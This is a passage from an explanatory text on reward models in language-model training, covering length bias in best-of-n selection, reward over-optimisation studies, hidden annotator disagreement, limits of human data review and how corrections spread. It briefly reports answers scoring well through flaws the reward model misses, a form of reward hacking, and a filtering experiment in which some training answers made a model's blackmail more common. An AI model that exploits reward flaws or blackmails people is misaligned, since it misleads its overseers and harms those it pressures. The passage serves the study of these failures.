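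Suppose the quality and length of answers are independent and normally distributed, and a reward model gives length half as much weight as quality. The higher-scoring of two answers will be 0.25 standard deviations longer than average, and the highest-scoring of 30 will be 0.91 standard deviations longer. The latter will also be much better than average, so the developer sees a real improvement and may not notice the added length. The next model learns from these longer answers, and another round of selection can make its answers longer still.

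The answers in Llama 2's comparisons grew longer over time. A bias towards length could help explain this, but the prompts also became harder, so the growth doesn't prove that there was such a bias.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Choosing answers by a reward model's score can eventually make the answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring this with people would take a great many judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, used the smaller models to select answers, and checked how the gold score changed.

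The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how much errors in the reward model reduce the gold score. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, choosing the best of 30 answers gives a score of 1.07. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. The researchers fitted their formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

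Random errors in the scores can't fully explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality, though by less than expected. So some answers must score highly because of flaws the reward model doesn't detect.

More comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, whereas four times as many comparisons did. Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of data, but a later study proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

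√min(ln *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm arises because *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *n* normally distributed values rises only with the square root of ln *n*. The formula also implies that *K* should grow with ln *M*, because allowing less divergence leaves information unused and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

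The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also held when they added random noise to the judge's choices.

If the number of comparisons limits the gain, going from 14,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million would increase the gain by only about 22%, ignoring the formula's constants. A further tenfold increase in comparisons would add 8%. This helps explain why small datasets can achieve so much and why a company competing for the last few per cent still buys more data.

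The formula also suggests that a single round of rejection sampling is fairly safe from this kind of over-optimisation. Choosing the best of 30 answers moves the model by at most 2.4 on the KL scale, while the limit for 1.4 million comparisons is their natural logarithm, about 14. Even if only one comparison in a thousand were relevant to a given prompt, the limit would be about 7. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further.

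Both studies treat the judge's standard as correct, so their results don't cover mistakes that most annotators share, which more comparisons only reinforce.

### Disagreements that a reward model hides

Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as random error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of cases. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000, they disagreed in 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone recorded a tie or only a slight preference.

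The researchers then looked for the causes in a sample of the disagreements. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

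Most of these disagreements come from differences in what people want, so training annotators better or giving them more time would not remove them. If one reader wants the full chemistry of stale bread and another wants two sentences, both can judge carefully and still choose different answers.

Reward models' scores mostly failed to reflect such splits. One model trained on HelpSteer2 gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when they disagreed. When annotators had strong and opposite preferences, the difference was 1.34. The model's scores were therefore somewhat closer together for disputed pairs than for clear wins, but the pattern was more like that for clear wins than for ties.

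Selection then hides the disagreement completely. If 60% of annotators prefer the detailed answer about bread, a reward model will usually score it higher, and rejection sampling can choose it every time rather than 60% of the time. As a result, the finished model gives everyone the majority's style. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. It scored 0.16 higher at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

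### What people can still inspect

A person who spent two minutes on each demonstration could read all 27,540 for Llama 2 in about 23 working weeks. At the same rate, the 25 million synthetic examples that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 would take more than 400 years, so people can only read a sample.

Reading a random sample of answers is a good way to find common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 has a fault, someone who reads 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If one in 100,000 has it, the chance falls to 3%, even though 25 million examples would contain about 250 cases.

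Reading the data also works only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful example. In Google's filtering experiments, using Gemini's answers to 89 of the 10,000 prompts made blackmail more common. The researchers had picked those prompts because they came from a safety dataset and at least one model had refused to answer. A reviewer looking for blackmail would have had no obvious reason to remove them. Testing the trained model can reveal such effects, but only for behaviours that someone thought to test.

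AI tools can help reviewers judge difficult answers. Shah and Farquhar report that people checked facts much better when an AI system gave them evidence, but adding the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. A reviewer judging the dry-air story might therefore do better with a link to a food-science textbook than with a fluent argument for one side.

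### How far a correction reaches

When people find a fault, they can correct it at several points. The later stages of training then determine how far the correction spreads.

| What people correct | What the correction reaches | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline | later human judgements, and answers that a model revises under the new text | judgements and answers made under the old guideline |
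| A set of comparisons | reward models and DPO runs that use the corrected set | answers that an earlier reward model selected |
| A reward model | every answer it scores from then on | demonstrations and answers already in the SFT data |
| A filter | the examples it removes or lets through | the same behaviour where other examples suggest it |

Correcting a guideline takes the least work, but the correction can be slow to take effect. Suppose annotators chose the longer of two equally good answers 64% of the time under the old guideline and 36% under the new one. If the developer adds one new comparison for every ten old ones, the longer answer is still the preferred one in 61% of the combined set. The developer has to relabel or discard old comparisons for the new rule to take full effect. A correction takes effect faster where a model revises answers under written principles, as with the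 first Gemini models.

Correcting comparisons changes an earlier stage of training, but the developer must also retrain any model trained on them. Even this may not be enough. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed every label in their synthetic dataset, the positions the model had learned in SFT still limited how far it shifted.

A corrected reward model influences the most new answers, because it scores all of them. It is also hard to inspect, since an ordinary reward model returns only a number. People can test for a bias toward longer answers, for example, by padding a correct answer with repetition and checking whether the score rises, but they have to suspect the bias first.

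Old answers can stay in the training data after all of these corrections. Meta trained later versions of Llama 2-Chat on the best answers from earlier ones, which helped restore lost skills but could also preserve an earlier reward model's mistakes. To remove those mistakes, a developer needs a record of which reward model selected each answer, and then has to rescore the answers or generate new ones. Google's filtering experiments suggest that generating new answers is better, because deleting the old ones may barely change the model's behaviour.
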